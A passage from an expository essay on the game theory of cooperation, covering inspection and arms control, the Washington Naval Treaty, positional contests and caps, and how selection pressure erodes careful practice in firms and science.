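If promises are not convincing, players need either evidence that is harder to fake, which inspection can supply, or a reason to cooperate on less evidence. Suppose a player gains from cooperating only if the other side is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate, and currently puts that chance at 50 per cent. An inspector never falsely accuses a cooperator and catches half of defectors. After a clean report, the chance that the other side is cooperating is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), which is exactly two-thirds. An inspector who catches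 more than half of defectors would therefore make cooperation worthwhile after a clean report. If the player starts out only 20 per cent confident, however, the inspector has to catch more than 87.5 per cent of defectors. Enemies therefore need much more intrusive inspection than wary friends do.

A player can also signal that he will cooperate by making a sacrifice that would not make sense if he meant to defect. Suppose he publicly throws away 1.5 points before the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. If he then defects, he gets at most 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, when he could have had at least 2 by defecting without the sacrifice. If he cooperates, he can still get 2.5. A partner who believes he is rational can therefore infer that he means to cooperate. Any sacrifice between 1 and 2 points works the same way, but it uses up more than half of what he would have gained from cooperation.

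Cooperating is less risky in small steps. Suppose the players split the same game into ten stages, each worth a tenth of the original payoffs, and the partner either always defects or cooperates until the other defects. A player who cooperates in the first stage and then copies his partner gets 4 in total with a cooperator and 1.8 with a defector. If he always defects, he gets 2.1 with a cooperator and 2 with a defector. Cooperating first is therefore better if he thinks the partner is at least 10 per cent likely to be a cooperator, compared with 67 per cent in a single all-or-nothing game. A known final stage destroys cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but not in a stag hunt, because nobody gains by defecting on a cooperator, even at the end.

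Insurance lowers the threshold without changing p. If compensation for a lone cooperator raises S from 0 to 1, the threshold falls from two-thirds to a half, and if S rises to 2 it disappears. Van Huyck et al. in effect tested this by making high effort free, so that a student who chose 7 lost nothing if somebody else chose 1. In the first round 84 per cent chose 7, and by the fifth 96 per cent did. Once effort was costly again, 84 per cent of the same students were choosing 1 within five rounds. They understood the game, but their good experience of one another did not keep effort high without the insurance. Myung and Romero (2013) varied the cost of effort in a similar game and found that effort fell as the cost rose.

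Insurance can work without ever paying out. One proposal in the 1970s was to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they emigrated. Jervis expected the guarantee to make them more likely to stay, since nobody would need to rush out ahead of the others. He calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma, but he also assumes that each was willing to stay if most of the others did, which is the incentive in a stag hunt. The treaty clause about ratification is the same kind of insurance.

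### The security dilemma

Cooperation is harder for states than for hunters because a state that arms for its own protection usually makes its neighbours less safe. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. One side's new weapons look like defection, which lowers the other side's p. They also make it more dangerous for the other side to be caught unarmed, which raises the threshold p it needs to cooperate.

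Britain's navy is one of Jervis's examples. Britain needed it to protect its shipping, but the same ships could raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis considers Grey half right, since the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but the Germans knew that the British navy could cut off their colonies and trade.

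The dilemma is milder if defending is easier than attacking, and if others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. When others can tell the difference, a state that wants only to keep what it has can protect itself without frightening anyone, and its choice of weapons is evidence of its intentions. The British navy could be used for both attack and defense, so having it didn't show what Britain wanted.

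Officials may not even notice the cooperative outcome. In 1903 a British army memorandum on a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did. It recommended building, and did not mention the possibility that neither would. Officials also tend to assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious. When the Senate discussed the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation which thought the treaty was directed against it should remember that the guilty flee when no man pursues. That reasoning treats a frightened state's objections as proof of its guilt.

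British leaders in the 1930s made the opposite mistake. Anxious not to repeat what they saw as the errors of 1914, they treated Hitler as an insecure statesman with limited grievances. Reassurance would have been the right policy if he had wanted security, but he wanted conquest.

### What inspectors see

Agreements to limit arms are rare, even though arming is expensive and inspection may calm suspicious states. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspection can also expose a state to attack. An inspector who checks a military base for forbidden missiles, for example, also learns how to attack it.

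Coe and Vaynman model two states, one of which could arm secretly while the other watches. For a deal to work, inspections must be likely enough to detect cheating that the inspected state would not risk it, which they call the transparency requirement. Under the security requirement, inspections must also not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the deal and attack, or to use what it has learned to build up its own arms. Suppose that deterring cheating takes a 70 per cent chance of detection, but any inspection regime with more than a 50 per cent chance of detection reveals enough to make an attack tempting. No level of inspection then meets both requirements, and the states go on arming although both would prefer a deal. The model implies that they could always reach one if inspections revealed nothing of military use.

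Their cases fit the argument fairly well. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore reassured nobody, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, France demanded inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its own weaknesses. The most successful agreements of the period covered only the largest warships, which spies could monitor from outside. Most Cold War agreements likewise limited weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help. The superpowers accepted inspections in the few cases where they thought these would reveal little else, as in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

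Arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. The trade-off cannot explain all of that spending, since the same states also had real quarrels and domestic lobbies for weapons. On domestic politics, Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a treaty only because neither side will accept inspections strict enough to satisfy them.

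The trade-off is worst for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian products, and for states that keep other secrets in the same buildings. This is why warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, observe that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree, so the problem extends beyond a few unusual weapons and will come up again with AI.

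### Verification where the temptation remains

Unlike a stag hunter, the state in Coe and Vaynman's model would gain by arming secretly. It holds back only because it would lose the other side's concessions if inspectors caught it cheating.

In a prisoner's dilemma, inspection can reliably record cheating, but it does not reduce cheating unless there are consequences. Repeated play can provide them by letting victims retaliate in later rounds, and good inspectors then help by exposing defections that would otherwise go unpunished. If a victim keeps cooperating after reading the inspectors' report, the other player still gains more by cheating than by cooperating.

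The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that this is how arms control usually goes. It says the United States is so eager to protect negotiations that it avoids acting on violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The paper is a polemic against arms control and gives a one-sided picture of American policy. Its reasoning is sound for opponents who want to cheat, but it does not apply to those who arm only out of fear.

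It is difficult to tell a frightened state from one that wants to exploit others, because an exploitative state has reason to pretend to be frightened. A state's explanations are therefore weak evidence, as Aumann argued about promises. Its past conduct is better evidence, especially from times when it had good information about its rivals. If it cheated while it knew they were keeping the agreement, it was not acting out of fear of being the only one to cooperate, and more inspectors would not have stopped it.

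## Positional competition and limits on the contest

Two navies can race because each wants to be the larger, even if they know each other's plans exactly and neither intends to attack. Inspections would not help, since the navies already have the information they need about each other. They are competing for a positional good. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) credits the term to Fred Hirsch, who introduced it in 1976, and uses it for goods whose value depends most strongly on how they compare with what others have.

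Frank, an economist at Cornell, asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people, he reports, take the smaller house. When he offers four weeks' holiday while others get six, or two weeks while others get one, most take the four weeks. Houses are therefore more positional than holidays, and this difference leads people to work longer to buy larger houses. Their neighbours do the same, so everyone ends up with the same rank and less time off. Frank argues that this race would not start if people cared as much about their rank in holidays as in housing, because the rank they lost in holidays would cancel the rank they gained in housing.

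People can compete for position without being envious. In the lecture *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, Frank (2004) gives the example of job candidates who buy expensive suits. An interviewer compares candidates with each other, so each has a reason to match the rest.

### What a contest costs

The standard model of such a contest goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, whose papers of 1967 and 1974 *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) cites as its origin. Each contestant's chance of winning equals his share of everyone's spending. If two rivals compete for a prize worth 100, and one spends x while the other spends y, the first can expect

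100x/(x + y) − x

Two identical rivals compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals his share of their total spending. If one spends x and the other spends y, another unit of spending adds 100y/(x + y)² to the first rival's expected winnings and costs him 1, so he stops when this gain equals the cost. Because the rivals are identical, x equals y and the condition becomes 100/(4x) = 1. Each spends 25, has an even chance of winning, and expects a net gain of 50 − 25 = 25. Together they spend half the value of the prize and end up with the same odds they started with.

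With n rivals competing for a prize worth 100, each spends 100(n − 1)/n². Ten rivals therefore spend 9 each, or 90 in total, and each has an expected gain of 1. *Optimal Sequential Contests* finds that if rivals spend in turn, even a small number can spend almost the prize's full value. However, *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that rivals who fight many battles for one prize always spend less than its full value on average, partly because a contestant who falls behind becomes discouraged.

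Now let a rule limit two rivals to 5 each. Their chances are still even, but each expects 45 instead of 25. If each can choose between spending 5 and spending 25, the payoffs are:

| | The other spends 5 | The other spends 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Spend 5 | 45 (R) | 11.7 (S) |
| Spend 25 | 58.3 (T) | 25 (P) |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which greed and fear are both 13.3, so an expected penalty above 13.3 would enforce the cap. The penalty would have to be a little higher if a cheat could spend any amount, because his best choice against a rival who spends 5 is about 17.4, which gives him a payoff of 60.3.

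### Hockey helmets

The best-known example of a limit that contestants want comes from ice hockey. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, begins with a 1969 *Newsweek* report, published after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick. Most players still went without helmets, and many believed that wearing one would put them at a disadvantage. One said that if the league made helmets compulsory, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". Don Awrey, who had seen Green's injury, said he would wear one from then on whatever anybody said, but Schelling remarks that television viewers in Boston knew he did not. A 2005 *Taipei Times* column on Schelling adds that players almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots, though it gives no details of any ballot.

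A hockey player without a helmet may see and hear slightly better, but that advantage disappears once nobody wears one. Players gave other reasons for going bareheaded too. The hockey star Bobby Hull blamed vanity, and some players feared that opponents would laugh at them. Schelling points out that choosing to wear a helmet may look cowardly, while nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. He also mentions boys who would never hire a dinner jacket for a school dance but liked the idea of being forced to. If ridicule had been the whole problem, the players would have been in a stag hunt, and enough volunteers could have made helmets respectable without a rule. The example therefore supports a compulsory limit only to the extent that playing bareheaded really did give an advantage.

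### Why some contestants refuse a cap

Farmers who run their filters all get cleaner water, but a helmet rule makes no team more likely to win. A spending cap only saves the contestants money and does not enlarge the prize, so each contestant will also ask what rank to expect under the cap.

Suppose the two rivals have already spent 20 and 10 when somebody proposes that both stop. Their chances of winning would stay at two-thirds and one-third. If they went on, each would raise its total to 25, so the leader would add 5, the laggard would add 15, and their chances would become even. Not counting past spending, the leader expects 66.7 from stopping and 45 from going on. The laggard expects 33.3 from stopping and 35 from going on, so it refuses to stop.

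Both sides could accept a different offer, in which the leader scraps 5 of its 20 units. The leader's chance of winning would then be 60 per cent and the laggard's 40 per cent, and each would do better than by racing. A poor laggard is also easier to satisfy than a rich one. If each unit costs the laggard twice what the leader pays, an open race would end with about 11 units for the laggard and 22 for the leader. The laggard's chance would still be one in three, so it would gain nothing by racing.

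Competitors who accept a cap may then spend on something it leaves out. Suppose each rival would spend 25 without a cap, and a cap of 5 leaves out a substitute that works half as well for the same money. Each rival would then spend another 15 on the substitute and expect a net gain of 30 instead of 45. The cap would save each of them 5 rather than the intended 20. It would save the full 20 only if the substitute were no more than a fifth as effective as the capped spending.

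Newcomers can also undermine an agreement to limit spending, because they haven't signed it. If two rivals keep to 5 each, a third contestant does best by spending about 21.6, which gives it a 68 per cent chance of winning. Each capped rival's expected net gain is then 10.8, slightly less than the 11.1 it would expect in a three-way race without limits. Schelling similarly argues that if enough whaling ships hunt without restraint, the others gain nothing by holding back, however many do so.

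### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ran into every one of these problems, yet it held for more than a decade. After the First World War, American building plans would have produced a fleet of 50 modern battleships, and Japan responded with a programme of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Britain had new designs ready but could hardly afford another race. The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the powers stop building capital ships (the largest warships) for ten years and scrap many of those they had or were planning. Article IV of the official text (FCDO 1924) allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The United States gave up 30 existing or planned ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17.

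Japan was the laggard, and its navy was divided. Its planners thought they needed 70 per cent of American tonnage to win a war, but the treaty gave them 60. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, accepted this because he expected a much richer United States to win an open race. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he also saw that American cuts would reduce the threat from the US fleet. Britain and the United States also promised not to build new bases in much of the Pacific. His aide Katō Kanji drew the opposite conclusion from American wealth, and wanted Japan to arm as heavily as it could. Like the poor laggard in the model, Japan could accept a lower rank because racing would probably not have improved it, and because the leader scrapped ships too.

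Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. Britain wanted 450,000 tons for its empire and offered the United States 300,000. France accepted limits on battleships only after winning concessions on cruisers and submarines. The treaty therefore set no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, according to the U.S. Navy's *Washington Naval Treaty*. It did limit each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but no navy was now willing to build a smaller one, and a race in "treaty cruisers" began. The powers met again in 1927 and 1930 to deal with it. Better drafting in 1922 would not have prevented this race, because the powers would not have agreed to the treaty without the exemptions.

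The capital ship limits worked better, and navies began to build battleships again only in the mid-1930s. The treaty was partly responsible, but Congress also disliked the American building plans and Britain was cutting its budget in a recession. Both countries would probably have cut back on shipbuilding even without a treaty.

Japan eventually rejected the ranking, and in December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Its ambassador, Saito, gave its aim as "the discontinuance of the ratio system" in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. Japan wanted the same upper limit for everyone and complained that the lower ratio injured its prestige. A month earlier, Carl Vinson, chairman of the US House Naval Affairs Committee, had ruled out parity. He said in a newspaper report headed *RATIO DEMANDS* that if Japan wrecked the treaty, he would insist on five American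 ships for every three Japanese. That would have preserved the old ratio at a higher cost to both countries. Japan now objected to any unequal limit, while an equal one would have ended the American lead.

Germany, a newcomer, had never signed the treaty, and in 1935 Britain made a separate naval agreement with it. France, which felt threatened by German rearmament, then started building battleships that took it past its treaty limit, and answered British protests by pointing to that agreement. The treaty expired at the end of 1936.

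### Taxes, smaller prizes and separate contests

Rules other than caps can also reduce spending in a contest. The table compares several rules for the same two rivals competing for a prize of 100.

| Rule | Each spends on the contest | Each can expect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 |
| Cap of 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Cap of 5, with a substitute half as effective | 20 | 30 |
| Tax of 100% on spending | 12.5, plus 12.5 in tax | 25 |
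| Tax of 400% on spending | 5, plus 20 in tax | 25 |
| Prize cut to 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Winner gets 70, loser gets 30 | 10 | 40 |

A tax leaves each rival's total bill at 25, but part of the money now goes to the treasury. The rivals gain only if the government uses it for something they value or lowers another tax. If the government cut a fixed 20 from each rival's other taxes, the 400 per cent tax would leave them with 45 each, the same as under the cap.

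Frank compares taxing positional spending to charging factories for their pollution. A commission that vetted the building plans of the rich would be intrusive, but a tax would still let the families who care most about a large house have one. In the 2004 lecture he argues for higher income tax on top earners. His better-known proposal is a progressive consumption tax, which a household would pay on its income minus its savings, at rates that rise with its spending. American law takes a similar approach to working hours, letting employers ask for more than 40 hours a week but requiring them to pay extra for the additional hours. The Taipei Times column defends this rule as a way to limit competition to stay latest at the office.

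A tax does not freeze the ranking, since contestants who are behind can still catch up by paying it. A broad tax also leaves fewer substitutes than a cap on one item. If a government taxed only suits, job candidates could spend their money on interview coaching instead. But a tax needs a government with authority over all the contestants, and Japan could not have taxed American battleships. A tax may also leave some people worse off. *Cardinal Sins?*, a study of conspicuous consumption, finds that the spending levels that maximise total welfare can leave the rich worse off than an unrestricted contest. The rich are then in the position of an upstream factory that has to pay for the damage it does to people downstream.

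Cutting the prize is the crudest remedy. It halves the spending in the table, but each rival ends up with 12.5 instead of 25 because half of the prize is gone. Moving part of the prize to the loser works much better. Each rival is then sure of 30, competes only for the remaining 40, and spends 10. The effect of a smaller prize also depends on the model. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes that in Tullock's contest the rivals spend the same share of the prize whatever its size. It analyses a different contest, with many winners, in which each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. In that contest, halving the award cuts the cost of effort to a quarter, and a large enough award can make contestants spend more in total than all the awards are worth.

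A prize can be divided differently only if somebody controls it, and sometimes nobody does. For example, families bid up the price of houses near good schools. A government could give all schools equal budgets, but Frank thinks this would only partly help, because pupils do better when their classmates come from richer families, and a budget cannot redistribute classmates.

Dividing one large contest into several small ones can also reduce waste. Ten rivals for a single prize of 100 spend 90 in total competing for it. If they compete in five pairs for prizes of 20, they spend 50 in total, and each rival's expected net gain rises from 1 to 5. Frank sees something like this in the labour market. Workers who care about rank can join a firm where they will be near the top, and workers who care less can earn more by accepting a low rank. Within each firm, pay then varies less than workers' output,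 which is a widespread pattern. Kashdan and Klein (2006) argue in *Assume the Positional* that various mechanisms already reduce the waste and that Frank overstates the case for government action.

Adding more contests does not help if the organisers profit from effort, as the auctioneer does in the dollar auction. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) models organisers who compete with each other for contestants. Even with this competition, it is an equilibrium for every organiser to choose a design that extracts the most effort, and no other outcome would be better for all the organisers.

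### How much people care about rank

The case for taxing consumption in general depends on how much people care about rank in different goods. In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of 257 staff and students at Harvard's School of Public Health. In one question, respondents chose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the lower income.

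That was a small and unusual group. *Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) asked 1,552 people in Germany similar questions and let them say that they had no preference. Almost 33 per cent chose receiving €3,000 a month while others received €2,000 over receiving €4,000 while others received €6,000. For leisure, 25 per cent chose rank, and for debt, 16 per cent did. Children's IQ was the only item on which more people chose rank than the higher absolute amount. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose rank on every item except debt, which suggests that the questions measure what they are supposed to.

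The order fits Frank's argument, but the argument depends on the gap between income and leisure, which is a modest eight points. An earlier study, *How Much do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (2005), found that rank also matters for holidays and insurance, and that absolute amounts matter for cars and housing. In *Positional preferences and efficiency in a dynamic economy*, Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner (2023) work out theoretical conditions under which concern for rank causes no waste.

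Some economists distrust the surveys altogether. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how the questions are worded and that people's actual choices show that they care about absolute income. Friedman, in *Relative vs Absolute Wealth and Revealed Preference*, suggests looking at migration. Someone who moves from a rich country to a poor one is likely to rise in rank, yet the large flows of migrants go the other way. This is good evidence that absolute income matters a lot, but weaker evidence against Frank, who holds that people compare themselves mainly with those close to them. Migrants may still be comparing themselves with their cousins at home.

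Frank's evidence from actual behaviour comes from housing. He and two colleagues compared 181 American school districts in 2000, using the ratio of family earnings at the 95th percentile to median family earnings. Each extra point on this ratio was associated with a median house price more than $38,000 higher, after allowing for median income and other factors. In Danville, Indiana, the ratio was 4.6 and the median house cost $130,900. In Mount Vernon, Illinois, where the median income was a third higher, the ratio was 2.0 and the median house cost $62,280. Frank's explanation is that the rich build larger houses, the families just below them follow, and so on down the income scale. But rich buyers can raise the price of scarce land even where nobody cares about rank, so the comparison cannot show whether concern for rank raised prices.

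These doubts weaken the case for a general tax on consumption more than the case for a rule limiting a single contest, because a candidate with no interest in clothes may still need an expensive suit to get the job.

### Useful by-products

Contests can also produce things that outsiders value. Companies racing for a patent, including those that lose, produce inventions, and a cap on their research would reduce the inventions as well as the waste. Suppose every unit that two rivals spend creates b units of benefit for other people. Without a cap, they spend 50 in total. A cap of 5 each reduces this to 10, which saves 40 and loses 40b in benefits, so the cap is worthwhile only if b is less than 1. The value of b may be close to zero when scientists polish grant applications and far above 1 when laboratories race to find a vaccine. If it is far above 1, a larger prize would do more good than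 a cap.

The rivals have no reason to care about b, because each gains 20 from the cap whether or not the public loses inventions. Schelling warns that organised restraint may benefit only the people who practise it, as when conspirators organise a monopoly. Manufacturers who agreed to stop improving their products would welcome the relief from competing, but their customers would be worse off. A vote among contestants, such as the hockey players' ballots, is therefore good evidence for a limit only when nobody outside the contest has much to lose from it.

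Frank and his critics disagree about how much the contest for highly paid jobs adds to total output. He has compared new hedge fund managers to newcomers in a crowded gold field, who mostly find gold that others would have found anyway. A reply from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes his statement that a slightly more talented chief executive or fund manager can add hundreds of millions of dollars to an organisation's annual profit. Both claims can be true, because a fund manager's profit on a trade may be another fund's loss, whereas a chief executive who runs factories better produces more goods. A tax on all high incomes treats the two jobs alike, so it discourages the useful effort along with the rest.

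A narrower rule can sometimes limit the harmful part of a competition without limiting the useful part. When firms skip tests to launch first, a minimum testing period prevents this and still lets them compete over design, which benefits their customers. A cap on development budgets would reduce the design work too.

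## Selection pressure and changes to what it rewards

A minimum testing period works on managers who want to test their products and are only afraid of launching late, because they can change their plans in response to the rule. But in the industry where careful firms had higher costs and closed, founders of new firms copied the careless firms that survived, and eventually hardly any manager there wanted to test.

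*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) lists three conditions for natural selection, which go back to Darwin. Members of a population must differ, the differences must affect how long members survive or how many successors they have, and successors must resemble the members they come from. Genes can produce this resemblance, but so can an apprentice learning his master's habits or a founder copying a successful firm. If careful and careless firms closed equally often, neither type would become more common. If founders chose their methods at random, the closure of careful firms would not make the next generation of firms less careful.

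To see how fast this works in a population of fixed cooperators and defectors who meet at random, let T, R, P and S again be 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let each player's payoff be the number of successors he leaves. If 90 per cent of the population cooperates, a cooperator averages 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, a defector averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, and the whole population averages 2.89. Writing x for the share of cooperators, the replicator equation in steps of one generation is

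next x = x × (cooperators' average payoff) / (population's average payoff)

The next share is therefore 0.9 × 2.7/2.89, or 84 per cent. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Generation | Cooperators | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.82 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.69 |
| 3 | 63% | 2.50 |
| 4 | 48% | 2.21 |
| 5 | 31% | 1.84 |
| 6 | 16% | 1.45 |
| 7 | 5% | 1.16 |

The better-paid type spread in every generation, yet the average payoff fell by more than half.

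### Markets without foresight

Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) applied this reasoning to markets long before anyone wrote down the replicator equation. Alchian objected to the textbook assumption that firms maximise profits, because a manager who cannot foresee the results of his decisions cannot pick the most profitable one. Firms that make losses still disappear, and those that make profits survive, whether their owners reasoned well, followed a habit or were lucky.

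Armen Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that all the long-distance traffic will soon be there, because everyone else will have run out of fuel. If the petrol moves to another road, some of the stranded travellers can drive on and the pattern of traffic changes, although no traveller has changed his route. Redirecting the traffic therefore requires moving the petrol, but not persuading any drivers.

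Alchian's wage example is closer to real business. Suppose wages rise and every employer tells a survey that he has not changed his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs, so more of them survive, and the industry's average use of labour still falls. Alchian compares imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. Firms copy whatever the successful ones seem to have in common, and some find a better method by accident because they copy badly.

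Survival is weak evidence that a firm has some useful trait. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses his lead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A hundred-year-old firm may also have survived by luck.

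The blog Nintil, in a reply to Alexander, objects that markets are not much like evolution. Evolution cannot prepare for a future shortage, whereas people can see one coming, and firms can learn from other firms without going bankrupt first. Alchian agrees that people plan, and adds planning to his model after showing what happens without it. But foresight does not always help, because a manager who notices that careless rivals are thriving can copy them this year, when a blind process would have taken a decade to close his firm. The main advantage of foresight is that people can understand the process they are in and ask somebody to change it.

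### The bad-science model

Smaldino and McElreath's example is academic research, where universities hire and promote people largely for the number of papers they publish. Their model has 100 laboratories, none of which cheats. The laboratories test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true, and they detect a true one 80 per cent of the time. Each laboratory has an effort level between 1 and 100, which represents the care it takes. More effort makes a laboratory less likely to mistake a false hypothesis for a true one, but it also means fewer studies. Journals publish every new positive result and no new negative ones.

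At each step one laboratory closes, the oldest of ten drawn at random. The laboratory with the best publication record among another random ten then founds a new one, which inherits its methods with an occasional small change. All laboratories start with an effort of 75. The model's formulas give these figures for new research:

| Effort | Studies per 100 steps | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 steps | Share of papers that are false |
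|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 63 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

A careless laboratory has an advantage because it does more studies and more of them come out positive. In the simulations, effort fell almost to its minimum, and most published findings were then false.

Some evidence suggests that this has happened in real science. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, in papers on the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect small effects was 24 per cent and did not rise over the period, although statisticians had been complaining about low power since 1962. Meanwhile, competition for jobs increased. Evolutionary biologists hired by the French research organisation CNRS in 2005 had 12.5 publications on average, while those hired in 2013 had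 22. But low power would also persist if researchers knowingly cut corners to get promoted, and Smaldino and McElreath concede that the data cannot separate the two explanations. Both probably contribute.

The obvious remedy, having laboratories check each other's results, slowed the decline in effort in the model but did not stop it. Effort fell to its minimum even when half of all studies were replications and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it.

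A simpler version of the model, with only careful and careless laboratories and no evolution, shows why. With enough replication, careful laboratories did better on average, but some careless ones escaped detection by luck and had the best records of all. Suppose careful laboratories score 8 and ten careless laboratories would each score 20, but three are caught and drop to −80. The careless laboratories then average −10, yet the seven that escaped have the highest scores in the field, so their students get the jobs. An expected penalty that would deter a player who compares average payoffs can therefore fail when only the top few reproduce.

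In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the model from its written description and found a programming error in the original. In the simulations where laboratories could evolve to replicate more, the error kept every laboratory at the starting rate of 1 per cent, so its inclination to replicate could not affect its success. With the error corrected, replication at first became much more common. A replication was worth only half as much as a new finding, but journals always published it, while at the start only one new study in eight gave a publishable result. After about 730,000 steps nearly every study was a replication, but laboratories were putting in so little effort that most new studies came out positive. New research then became more rewarding than replication again, and replication declined. Effort ended up as low as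 in the original simulations, so the original conclusion stood.

### Newcomers, variants and locusts

The scientists might agree to work carefully. Such an agreement can hold if everyone who matters has signed it and wants the result, but selection keeps producing members who have not signed and do not want it. Suppose that everybody in the earlier prisoner's dilemma population has promised to cooperate and does so, except for one newcomer in every thousand, who defects. With the same payoffs, the newcomer's type makes up 9 per cent of the population after nine generations and a majority after fourteen, even though the signatories all keep their promise. Newcomers can also come from within the group. A laboratory founded by a careful researcher's student may differ slightly from its parent, and the student never promised anything.

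Smaldino and McElreath give a further reason why scientists could not solve the problem by cooperating. Careful work benefits everyone by adding to knowledge, but a young researcher needs publications to get a job. Unless cooperating also helps scientists get jobs, as defecting does, cooperators will disappear from the profession however much good they do. In the commons experiments, a scolding often stopped people who had broken an agreement, but under selection it does little against a type of scientist who does not mind being scolded.

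In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith complained that *Meditations on Moloch* conflates two problems that need different solutions. In an arms race or a wasteful scramble for land, all the competitors would prefer a calmer arrangement, so they have a reason to negotiate one. A type that cared only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible would have no such reason. Carlsmith calls such types locusts, though he came to regret the word. They like the race, so nobody can offer them anything that would make them agree to stop it.

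Whether good values can survive competition with locusts depends on what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that someone with good values is at no inherent disadvantage, because he can copy whatever his rivals do to gain power and then use it for better ends. Carlsmith's example is a race for resources between a utilitarian and a being that wants as many paperclips as possible. They gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they make with them. Both want resources left at the end, so both would gain from agreeing not to waste them.

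Locusts break the symmetry because they have no use for resources except to grow. Suppose one population reinvests everything and grows by 5 per cent a year, while another, initially the same size, spends some of its income on music, leisure and care of the weak and grows by 4 per cent. After a hundred years the second population makes up 28 per cent of the total, and after five hundred years less than 1 per cent. It could copy the locusts and postpone that spending, but it would have to keep postponing it for as long as it competed with locusts.

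Carlsmith lists other ways in which the assumption may fail. Good people may refuse to lie or to use a strategy that causes great suffering, may have frail dependants to protect, and may stop to think when a rival does not. He allows that locusts might not win, because a population that has stopped growing can keep what it has if territory is much easier to defend than to seize. He adds that intelligent locusts might have some of the things that people value, such as consciousness. He argues only that a world of unlimited competition is likely enough to be very bad that nobody should accept it by default.

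### Critical mass and penalties

Selection does not always make a population worse off. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, cooperators multiply faster than defectors once they make up more than two-thirds of the population. This matches the two-thirds confidence that a player who could choose needed in his partner's cooperation. Cooperators will slowly take over a population if they start at 70 per cent of it, but will slowly die out if they start at 60 per cent.

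Seeding can therefore replace assurance. If 600 out of 1,000 firms cooperate, bringing in 201 more cooperators pushes the share past two-thirds, and after that the newcomers need no further help. Closing 101 of the defectors would have the same effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, such efforts have no lasting effect. If the cooperators' share were restored to 90 per cent after the fourth generation, it would be back at 48 per cent after the eighth.

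A penalty works under both choice and selection, and the minimum effective size is the same, but different things count as penalties. A rational player responds to anything he dislikes, including shame or a threat that nobody ever has to carry out. Under selection, a penalty has to reduce whatever determines survival, and it has to do so for every new defector.

### Whole cages of hens

Wilberg at first drew a bleak conclusion from the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma. He argued that spreading altruism through a culture cannot work, because altruists decline from any starting share below 100 per cent. Changing the payoffs could work in principle, but the model covers all of a society's dealings, so somebody would have to change the entire system at once. A treaty on one weapon or better management at one company would not be enough. Little except Alexander's Gardener could make such a change.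 On a more moderate version of the argument, only a changed fitness criterion or a single dominant actor can overcome selection.

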